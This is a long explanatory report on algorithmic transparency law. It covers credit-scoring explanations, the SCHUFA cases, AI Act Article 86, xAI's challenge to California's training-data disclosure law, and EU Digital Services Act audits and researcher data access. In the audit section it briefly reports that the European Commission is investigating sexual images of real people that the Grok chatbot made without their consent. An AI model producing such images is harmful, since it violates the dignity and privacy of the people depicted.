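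70 ÷ 35 = 2 points per month

70 ÷ 1,400 = 0.05 points per euro

A second letter would reveal the rest of the formula. Suppose it goes to someone with 10 months at his address, an income of €2,000, no missed payments and a score of 420. Subtracting 20 points for the address and 100 for the income leaves the starting value of 300. The first applicant would therefore have scored 460 without her missed payment, so the penalty must be 80 points.

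Rounding the numbers doesn't help much. If the agency wrote "about three years" and "about €1,500", a rival would estimate that a month was worth about €42 of income, close to the true figure. Mentioning only the missed payment would be safer. Even someone who knew the score and the pass mark could then tell only that the penalty was at least 70 points.

A real scoring formula has more inputs, so a rival would need more letters to work it out, but could collect them from willing applicants. Agencies therefore have a legitimate reason to resist very exact explanations, though it is weaker than it looks because a rival with the formula would still lack the agency's records of who missed which payments. A few letters would reveal much less about a large neural network, since each describes how the model behaves for people similar to one applicant.

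### When the explanation does not match the model

An explanation can match a person's score exactly and still be false. Suppose the agency tells the first applicant that her score is 260 plus 0.05 times her income, and that nothing else counts. This gives 260 + 120 = 380, the score she got. She could expose the error only by finding someone with the same income and a different score, such as a person with no missed payments who scored 460. This is why the Austrian expert wanted a list of other people's results.

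An explanation is called faithful if it matches what the model computed. If a simple formula produces the score, the agency can give a faithful explanation by copying out the relevant part. A neural network has no short formula to copy, so companies often produce a simplified account afterwards, for example by testing how small changes to an applicant's data affect the score.

A simplified account of the model can be badly wrong. Suppose the real model ignores missed payments once someone has lived at an address for 24 months, but otherwise works like the formula above. The first applicant, at 20 months, still scores 380. Small changes to her time at the address suggest that each extra month adds two points, so she would conclude from a simplified account that she must wait 35 months. In fact she needs to wait only four, because at 24 months the penalty disappears and her score rises to 300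 + 48 + 120 = 468.

A good average result can also hide many bad explanations. Suppose a simplified version gives the same decision as the real model for 950 of 1,000 applicants, or 95%. If the real model refused 100 people and the simplified version would have passed 30 of them, its account of the decision is wrong for 30% of those refused, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

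Northpointe's simplified equation for COMPAS is a real example of an unfaithful explanation, because it did not match the actual scores. Defendants who relied on it would have misjudged how their age affected their scores.

Agencies can avoid some of these errors by running the changed application through the real model before they send a counterfactual explanation. If the model passes the applicant once her missed payment is removed, the agency can truthfully tell her that she would have passed without it, however complicated the model is. The result doesn't show that the model was right to count the payment so heavily.

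SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three German researchers who found that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot show people whether a decision about them was wrong. It also cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and a systematic review that found most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

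The German finding is easy to understand for methods that divide a score among its inputs. In the example, the starting value of 300, plus 40 points for the address and 120 for income, minus 80 for the missed payment, gives 380. The total would be the same even if missed payments had nothing to do with whether people pay their phone bills. To find out whether the two are related, someone has to compare many people's scores with what they later paid, as ProPublica did with COMPAS scores and arrests.

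An explanation can still expose a wrong entry in someone's record or an input that the law forbids, so "regulatory fiction" is probably too harsh. But a regulator should not treat a clear explanation as evidence that the model is accurate or fair.

### SCHUFA in the German courts

The CJEU's rulings left national courts to decide how much detail credit agencies must give. In Germany, four cases against SCHUFA reached the Federal Court of Justice, the country's top civil court. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, describes the issue as whether and to what extent SCHUFA must tell people how it arrived at their scores.

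In October 2026 Germany's top civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the agency must explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They sent the four cases back to a court in Dresden for rehearing.

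In the example above, an agency could explain its weighting by telling applicants that missed payments count heavily and time at an address counts for little, or by giving them the numbers −80 and 2. The description would help applicants decide what to challenge without revealing much to a rival. The numbers would be easier to test but would expose the formula. The main question left for the court in Dresden is how much detail SCHUFA must give.

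### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only when a decision is fully automated or lenders rely heavily on an automated score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the remaining cases. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Article 86 right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output.

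The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. The decision being explained must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, which in CK's case would have been the phone company. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other EU or national laws can restrict it.

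It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, this postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the impact assessments that the Act requires from credit scorers.

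The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

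The Act exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If a private credit agency keeps its old model, its customers could therefore have only their GDPR rights.

Two courts have already asked the CJEU about Article 86 of the AI Act. In the first case, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that he was entitled to an explanation of how the company automatically calculated its fees. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the Bulgarian court referred 17 questions. The customer may struggle to rely on Article 86, since calculating a phone bill does not obviously fall under any of the Act's high-risk uses.

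The second case, which EU Law Radar summarises, is about whether an expert can satisfy the right to an explanation by checking an algorithm's result. Such a check could catch an error that the affected person would miss, but it would not tell that person why the system reached its result. It therefore seems a poor substitute for the explanation that Article 86 describes. Smith (May 2026) argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had problems besides timing.

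### Proposed changes to the GDPR

A separate part of the EU's digital omnibus would change the GDPR. The European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. The phone operator that refused CK could defend its automated credit check without showing that its staff could not have done the check themselves.

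The proposal would also let companies refuse, delay or charge for some requests for personal data, for example by claiming they were abusive or excessive. This could matter more to someone in CK's position than the change to Article 22. CK spent years getting courts to enforce her request, and another ground for refusal would give a company one more point to litigate.

EU governments have resisted some of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the governments, appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It must still negotiate the final law with the European Parliament and the Commission.

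## xAI's challenge to California's training data law

In Europe, the explanation of a credit score goes to the person scored, but California requires companies that make generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Generative AI produces text, images, video or audio. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and violates its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

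### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post documentation about their training data on their websites. They must also post it before releasing a new system, or an update that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems that serve only to protect security and integrity or to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

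The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least 12 topics:

- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how they serve the system's purpose;
- how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information;
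- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why;
- when the developer collected the data and when it first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data, which are artificial data modelled on real examples.

Developers may give the number of data points as a general range. The law doesn't specify how long or detailed the summary must be, and doesn't provide for anyone to check it against the data. It sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) says any enforcement would probably come from the state's attorney general under California's Unfair Competition Law.

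OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little a developer may think it has to publish. The summary is under 300 words long and covers all the company's systems together. It describes the amount of data as "datasets containing trillions of tokens", where a token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word. Two trillion tokens would fit that description, and so would 90 trillion. The other answers are similarly broad:

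| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, material from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
| Copyright | Some data may be under copyright, and some are in the public domain |
| Personal information | Some data may include it, although the company takes steps to reduce it |
| Cleaning | A variety of techniques, to improve performance and accuracy |
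| Dates | Collection began in about 2018 and continues; first use was in 2021 |

Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, considers an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a range of dates to look into, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Under European rules, OpenAI publishes a separate document for a single model, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the types and quantities of data used to train that model and its later releases.

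### The property claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, meet the legal test for a trade secret, and that publishing them would destroy their value.

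The trade secret argument is strongest for data sources. Any developer can download rulings from court websites to train a model on law. But if one developer finds better material on a less obvious site, a rival that learned the site's name could collect the same material at once, without having to find out which sites were useful. Even a list of public sources can therefore be valuable, because rivals don't know which combination works. xAI argues that dataset sizes would show rivals how much data they lack, and that cleaning methods would show which data it considers most useful. It requires staff to sign confidentiality terms and gives them access only to the datasets they need, for as long as a project needs them.

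xAI then offers two ways to classify the loss as a taking. One is that the state would be appropriating the right to exclude others, which is a basic part of owning anything. A landowner who must let strangers cross a field still has the field, but a company that must publish a secret no longer has a secret.

The other uses a balancing test that weighs the owner's expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action. xAI began developing its models in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, so it could not have planned for the law. It expects a severe loss because rivals could copy what made its models better. It also objects that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential and would mainly benefit competitors with the expertise to use that information. Sokhansanj agrees that applying the law to older models could strengthen the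 claim.

California argues on appeal that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Other companies' conduct supports the state, since OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing. xAI itself posted a limited summary the day after it sued, and maintains that the summary reveals no trade secrets.

The property dispute is therefore mostly about what the state might demand next. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the state argued that xAI had no standing to sue, but would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. The judge decided that this created a credible threat of enforcement and let the case proceed. It is also unclear whether a developer could withhold its trade secrets. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative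 AI Training Data Transparency Bill* notes that AB 2013 doesn't explicitly permit this, but doesn't override existing trade secret protection either.

### How specific a company must be about its secret

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it until the case was over. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal ruled on 4 March 2026 that it had not.

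xAI's property claim was weak because it described the AI industry more than xAI's own data. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, the group of western states that includes California, require a company to identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land, xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter commercially. But it didn't allege that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but could not tell whether xAI's were, because of what he called its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

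A company can meet this requirement without making its secret public, because courts can receive such details confidentially. xAI could have told the judge in a sealed filing that it had licensed a particular archive that no rival had, what it paid, and how much the archive improved Grok. The judge could then have considered whether a high-level summary would have to name the archive. If "licensed news archives" would be enough, xAI could comply and keep its secret.

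Requiring a company to name each secret and explain why rivals would value it would also help in disputes over auditors' access, because the company could no longer use one secret as a reason to withhold everything else. Germany's top civil court took a similar position when it rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of secrecy.

### The free speech claim

The First Amendment protects the right not to say things, including plain facts. xAI argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and must therefore pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason for the law and to fit the law closely to that reason. The company relies partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to submit reports on their content moderation policies.

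xAI also accuses the state of favouring some viewpoints, because the law exempts security, aviation and defence systems and the legislative record mentions finding bias in training data. This is a weaker argument. The exemptions depend on what a system is for, not on any opinion, and Bernal found that the passage about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

xAI argues more convincingly that the law is a poor way to inform consumers. Most people choose a model by how well it works, and few could judge it from the size of its datasets. xAI says test results from developers or "outside certifiers" would be more useful. This is close to an argument for audits, although xAI makes it only as a reason to strike down a law requiring a different kind of disclosure.

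The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning on speech. He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give potential customers information about a product. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data before relying on it.

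The consumer Bernal imagined would learn nothing useful from OpenAI's summary, which does not mention whether the company used medical data. This is the main weakness in California's position. Accepting summaries this vague would put few of developers' secrets at risk but give consumers very little, while requiring enough detail to help that consumer would make xAI's property claim more serious.

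Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the free speech question, but did not yet think it likely. Evidence at a later stage might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than it needs to.

xAI's remaining claim was that the law is too vague to follow, since a developer can't know whether to write 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal replied that the list of topics gives developers adequate guidance at this stage, and that xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

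### The appeal

In its opening brief in May 2026, xAI argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had described as generally insufficient. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company complained that he had ruled against it by speculating that the state might later prove a stronger interest. The criticism is reasonable, because the state has to justify the law under the intermediate test.

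California wants the appeals court to use a more lenient test for factual information about products. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, also favours relaxed review in its brief supporting the law, as described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Bernal had been tempted by the lenient test but declined to use it, because the Supreme Court has seldom applied it outside cases about misleading advertising.

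The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for the state because the law requires summaries to cover at least 12 topics and sets no maximum. The court is deciding only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI for now, so its ruling need not settle whether the law is constitutional. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over, but developers must still publish their summaries meanwhile.

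A broad ruling for xAI on free speech grounds could also endanger state laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage risks, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win.

### Publication and confidential audits

No judge in the case has ruled on audits, but a law requiring confidential access for an auditor would probably be considerably easier to defend against xAI's property claim than one requiring publication. The claim depends on xAI losing its power to keep rivals out, and a company keeps most of that power when it shares a secret under a duty of confidence. xAI's own evidence supports this. To prove that training data can be secret, the company cites protective orders from other lawsuits against AI developers, similar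 to those in the DNA software cases.

Sokhansanj also argues that laws reduce the risk of a successful property claim when they send information to regulators or let developers black out trade secrets before publication, though these provisions may also reduce transparency. A promise of confidentiality can restrict the state later, because whether a taking has occurred depends partly on what the owner could reasonably expect when it developed the information. A developer that shared data under such a promise would probably have a stronger claim if the state then published the data.

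Confidentiality doesn't remove the objection entirely. An auditor may need to see the datasets themselves, and leaking those would do far more damage than leaking a summary. Confidentiality also does less to answer the free speech claim, since a company that must write a report for a regulator is still being made to speak. The social media law in *X Corp.* faced strict scrutiny even though it took the form of required reports. A law that lets an auditor inspect existing records and write the conclusions might be safer because it requires less speech from the company.

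Inspection would also answer questions that the published summaries leave open. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which supporters of AB 2013 warn that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, where a model's score is inflated because it trained on the test questions. CAIDP, one of the groups behind the brief, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so. OpenAI's summary doesn't show whether it removed such data. An auditor with access to the data could search for the test questions or the dangerous material and report the result without naming any sources.

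## Yearly audits and researcher access at large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) opens the largest online platforms to outside checks in two ways. Article 37 requires each platform to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 lets researchers apply for a platform's data, including internal data that a national regulator can require the platform to hand over. The platforms published 42 audit reports in the first two yearly rounds, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had approved no requests for internal data.

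Both duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Nearly half of the companies covered are not American (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They include AliExpress, TikTok, Zalando and Pornhub. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against these companies, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. ChatGPT counts as a search engine, partly because the DSA has no category for AI chatbots. It has 159.1 million users in the EU and must comply by the end of December 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

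### How an audit works

The platform itself must first assess, once a year, the "systemic risks" that its design, algorithms and users create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce them. For example, a company that runs a video app might find that its feed keeps offering dieting videos to teenagers who have watched one. The company would estimate how often this happens and how much harm it does, and might then limit how many such videos appear in a row.

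An outside firm then tests whether the platform has met its obligations. The accounting firm Deloitte counted 178 of them in the first round. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, let it onto the premises and answer its questions. The DSA makes no exception for trade secrets, but the auditor must keep what it learns confidential. A firm cannot do the audit if it sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year, or if its fee depends on the result.

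Auditors use two kinds of test. To check whether the app replies to people who report illegal videos, they can examine the procedure and software that should send the replies (a test of controls) or draw a random sample of reports and look for the replies (a substantive test). If 5% of reports had gone unanswered, the chance that 60 sampled reports would all have replies would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample of 60 is good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Auditors can't do a comparable calculation for the dieting videos, because there is no agreed way to count the harm and no agreed limit on it.

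For each obligation, the auditor can give one of three opinions:

- positive, if the platform complies;
- positive with comments, if it complies but should improve something;
- negative, if it does not comply.

The auditor can also decline to reach a conclusion, but must explain why. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. Any opinion that is not positive must come with recommendations, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The platform then has a month to reply in writing, either adopting each recommendation or justifying its refusal and describing what it will do instead.

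Within three months of the audit, the platform publishes its risk assessment, the audit report and its reply. It may first remove confidential information and anything that would weaken its security or harm users. Google (2025), for example, labels its published reply a "Non-Confidential Version". The Commission and the national regulator receive the full documents, with the platform's reasons for the cuts.

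### What the auditors concluded

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). For example, EY audited Google Search, Deloitte audited Booking.com and KPMG audited AliExpress. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors under New York's hiring law, audited Wikipedia. In the second round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

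KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A platform can fail its audit by breaking one rule out of many, which is the only reason the overall opinions look alarming. In the most common failure in 2025, which auditors recorded in 43% of reports, the service did not promptly tell people who had reported illegal content what it had decided and how they could challenge the decision.

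The results are also a poor guide to which services are safe. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025, and the only service with a fully positive report was Stripchat, a pornography site. Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

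Readers can't easily check the auditors' work either. KPMG found that only some reports set out the testing method for each obligation. Albert adds that the reports are usually vague about the evidence the auditors relied on.

The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. In one of the published reports, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

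### Where auditors declined to conclude

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group. It advises that auditors should often give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusion on systemic risk for this reason. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

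The second round produced a similar number of gaps. KPMG gives these figures for the main duties on systemic risk:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how algorithms, moderation, advertising and data use affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

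FTI did not follow the guidance when it audited X in 2024. Although the Commission was already investigating X, FTI concluded that the company had failed to assess properly how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had written a separate assessment of the data risks but couldn't produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk and had not considered that leaving the posts up might increase it.

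X refused to carry out the recommendations, partly because the Commission might later disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which followed the coalition's guidance and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. BDO gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. KPMG's percentages for single obligations leave out the cases in which auditors declined to conclude, so changes like this one may explain some of the improvement between 2024 and 2025.

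The auditors have a point about the evidence, since the Commission can demand documents from a company and interview its staff. An auditor who finds nothing wrong could also give the company a useful defence. But investigations take years. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that this risk had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the findings. Meanwhile, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no conclusion on systemic risk in the first round and no overall opinion in the second.

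The same thing could happen with generative AI. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, made of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X's 2026 risk assessment treats such images mostly as something people make elsewhere and post on X. An auditor who followed the coalition's guidance would not give an opinion on whether this treatment of the risk was good enough.

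### Can accounting firms judge systemic risk?

Auditors find the duties on systemic risk hard to apply. KPMG attributes the many comments in this area to the broad and subjective interpretation of the law, and sees a need for more guidance. In the first round, most auditors responded by checking procedures. For example, platforms must assess systemic risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none of the three said that a particular feature should have been assessed. Albert objects that this approach largely leaves platforms to set the standards for judging their own work.

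Checking procedures still has some value. FTI noticed that X couldn't produce an assessment it claimed to have written, and it didn't need a theory of how social media affects democracy to do so. But a platform with well-kept records can pass the same check while its feed does a lot of harm.

Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the methods were inconsistent and lacked technical depth. They propose testing the algorithms' behaviour directly. An auditor could set up accounts that act like 15-year-olds, let them watch a few dieting videos and record what the app recommends next. This would be far better evidence about the feed than a policy document, but it would not settle whether the app had broken the law. If dieting videos made up 30% of what the accounts saw, for example, someone would still have to decide whether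 that was too much.

The Commission has started to answer such questions for children. In its July 2025 guidelines, it says that asking users to state their age is not sufficient, and that services with high-risk content should verify it. The guidelines aren't binding, but most companies now compare their child protection measures with them, and an auditor of a site like Pornhub can use them to test for something definite. Agreed standards would therefore help accounting firms considerably, but they would not be enough alone, because FTI was willing to criticise X without them. Other firms, which like FTI are paid by the companies they audit, were more cautious.

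### How researchers request internal data

Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator. Ireland's, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision on most applications because most of the platforms have their European headquarters there. Its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation;
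- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose their funding;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- ask only for data that their research needs;
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
- publish the results free of charge.

They must also first consider whether public data would be enough. A newsroom such as Lighthouse Reports, which obtained Rotterdam's welfare model, would probably not meet the first condition.

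The Commission's delegated act setting out the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers had made 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official confirmed that none of the researchers had obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In a talk on 16 September, Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, reported that regulators still hadn't approved any applications (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

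In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a research team describes the rejection of its request for data from TikTok. The Irish regulator took the full 80 working days that the rules allow and found that the application did not meet five of the seven conditions. For example, the team had not proved its status or its security arrangements, or justified the data and period it had asked for.

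That last condition is difficult to meet because researchers don't know exactly what data a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers comparing several platforms must also apply to each one separately. A study of an election or a new feature could easily be out of date before the data arrived, though some of the refusals may be justified and a new procedure is bound to be slow at first.

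### Secrecy and privacy in a data request

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. When it asks for an amendment, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

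Suppose researchers ask the company behind the video app for a list of every video the app recommended to a sample of teenagers, along with the scores its algorithm used to rank those videos. The company could object that the scores would help a rival copy the algorithm. It might offer the list without the scores, or let the researchers analyse the scores on its own computers and take away only the results. The list would be enough to study how often teenagers see dieting videos, but the researchers would need the scores to study why they see them.

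The regulator deals with users' privacy when it vets the researchers, before the amendment stage, and privacy is not a separate ground for an amendment. Applicants need a data management plan and an assessment of the risks to the people whose data is involved, and they have to meet recognised security standards. The regulator also decides how the researchers will get access, which for sensitive data can mean working in a secure environment instead of receiving a copy. The platform can suggest a method, but under the delegated act, available on EUR-Lex, the suggestion does not bind the regulator.

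These rules are sensible as written. A secure environment might have let Rotterdam share its welfare records with reporters without exposing anyone. Weller noted that platforms had called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling data to paying customers. Until a regulator approves a request, nobody can know how often platforms will invoke trade secrets or how good the alternatives they offer will be.

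### Research without permission

Researchers can avoid this procedure by collecting data themselves, but a platform can cite privacy to stop them. In 2020 researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021 it closed their accounts, arguing that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it and that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public.

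Two days later Samuel Levine, then the acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter undercut Facebook's legal excuse but did not require Facebook to restore the accounts.

Breaking a website's terms for research is probably not a crime in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to test job sites for discrimination with fake accounts, and a federal judge concluded that breaching the sites' terms would not by itself violate the main federal law on computer crime. A company can still sue for breach of contract, as X did in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the platform for its reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case about eight months later, but a small research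 group might have given up before then. The judge found that X was trying to punish the center for its speech.

### The fine on X and the findings on Meta and TikTok

The DSA gives researchers a right to study public data, such as posts that anyone can see. Researchers apply directly to the platform and do not need to belong to a research organisation. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only the data they need, according to the European Commission (2025).

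On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, for breaking the rule on researcher access to public data and two other rules. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) reports that X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X's official access procedure had restrictive eligibility rules, delays, tight quotas and too few staff to handle requests. The other two breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

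X had turned away researchers from outside the EU, claiming data protection grounds. The Commission replied that the research has to concern risks in the EU but the researcher doesn't have to live there, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The decision also prevents platforms from banning scraping by contract or using high prices to restrict research. This would have helped the Ad Observatory only partly, because its volunteers copied advertisements from their own feeds rather than from public pages.

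X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court but also submitted a compliance plan, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, so researchers may not see all the changes until January 2027. In another conference report, Bruns cites a tracker in which researchers record their own access applications. X had rejected about three quarters of the applications made to it, while TikTok had approved about three quarters of its own.

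The yearly audits gave little warning of these problems. In the 2025 round, KPMG found no negative opinions on access to public data, and the auditors gave no conclusion for about a quarter of the services.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta both made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already improved its tools. TikTok said it had given access to almost 1,000 research teams and that loosening its safeguards could put the DSA and the GDPR in conflict. It asked regulators to explain how to comply with both.

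TikTok's request is reasonable, since even public posts can reveal a person's health or politics once someone collects thousands of them. But the DSA already requires researchers to protect personal data, so the conflict is a better argument for specific safeguards than for incomplete data. Both companies have since made binding commitments, but these don't resolve the findings on researchers' access. TikTok's commitments concern advertising, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes. Meta's, which the Commission accepted on 30 November 2026, concern the reporting of illegal content and complaints about moderation.

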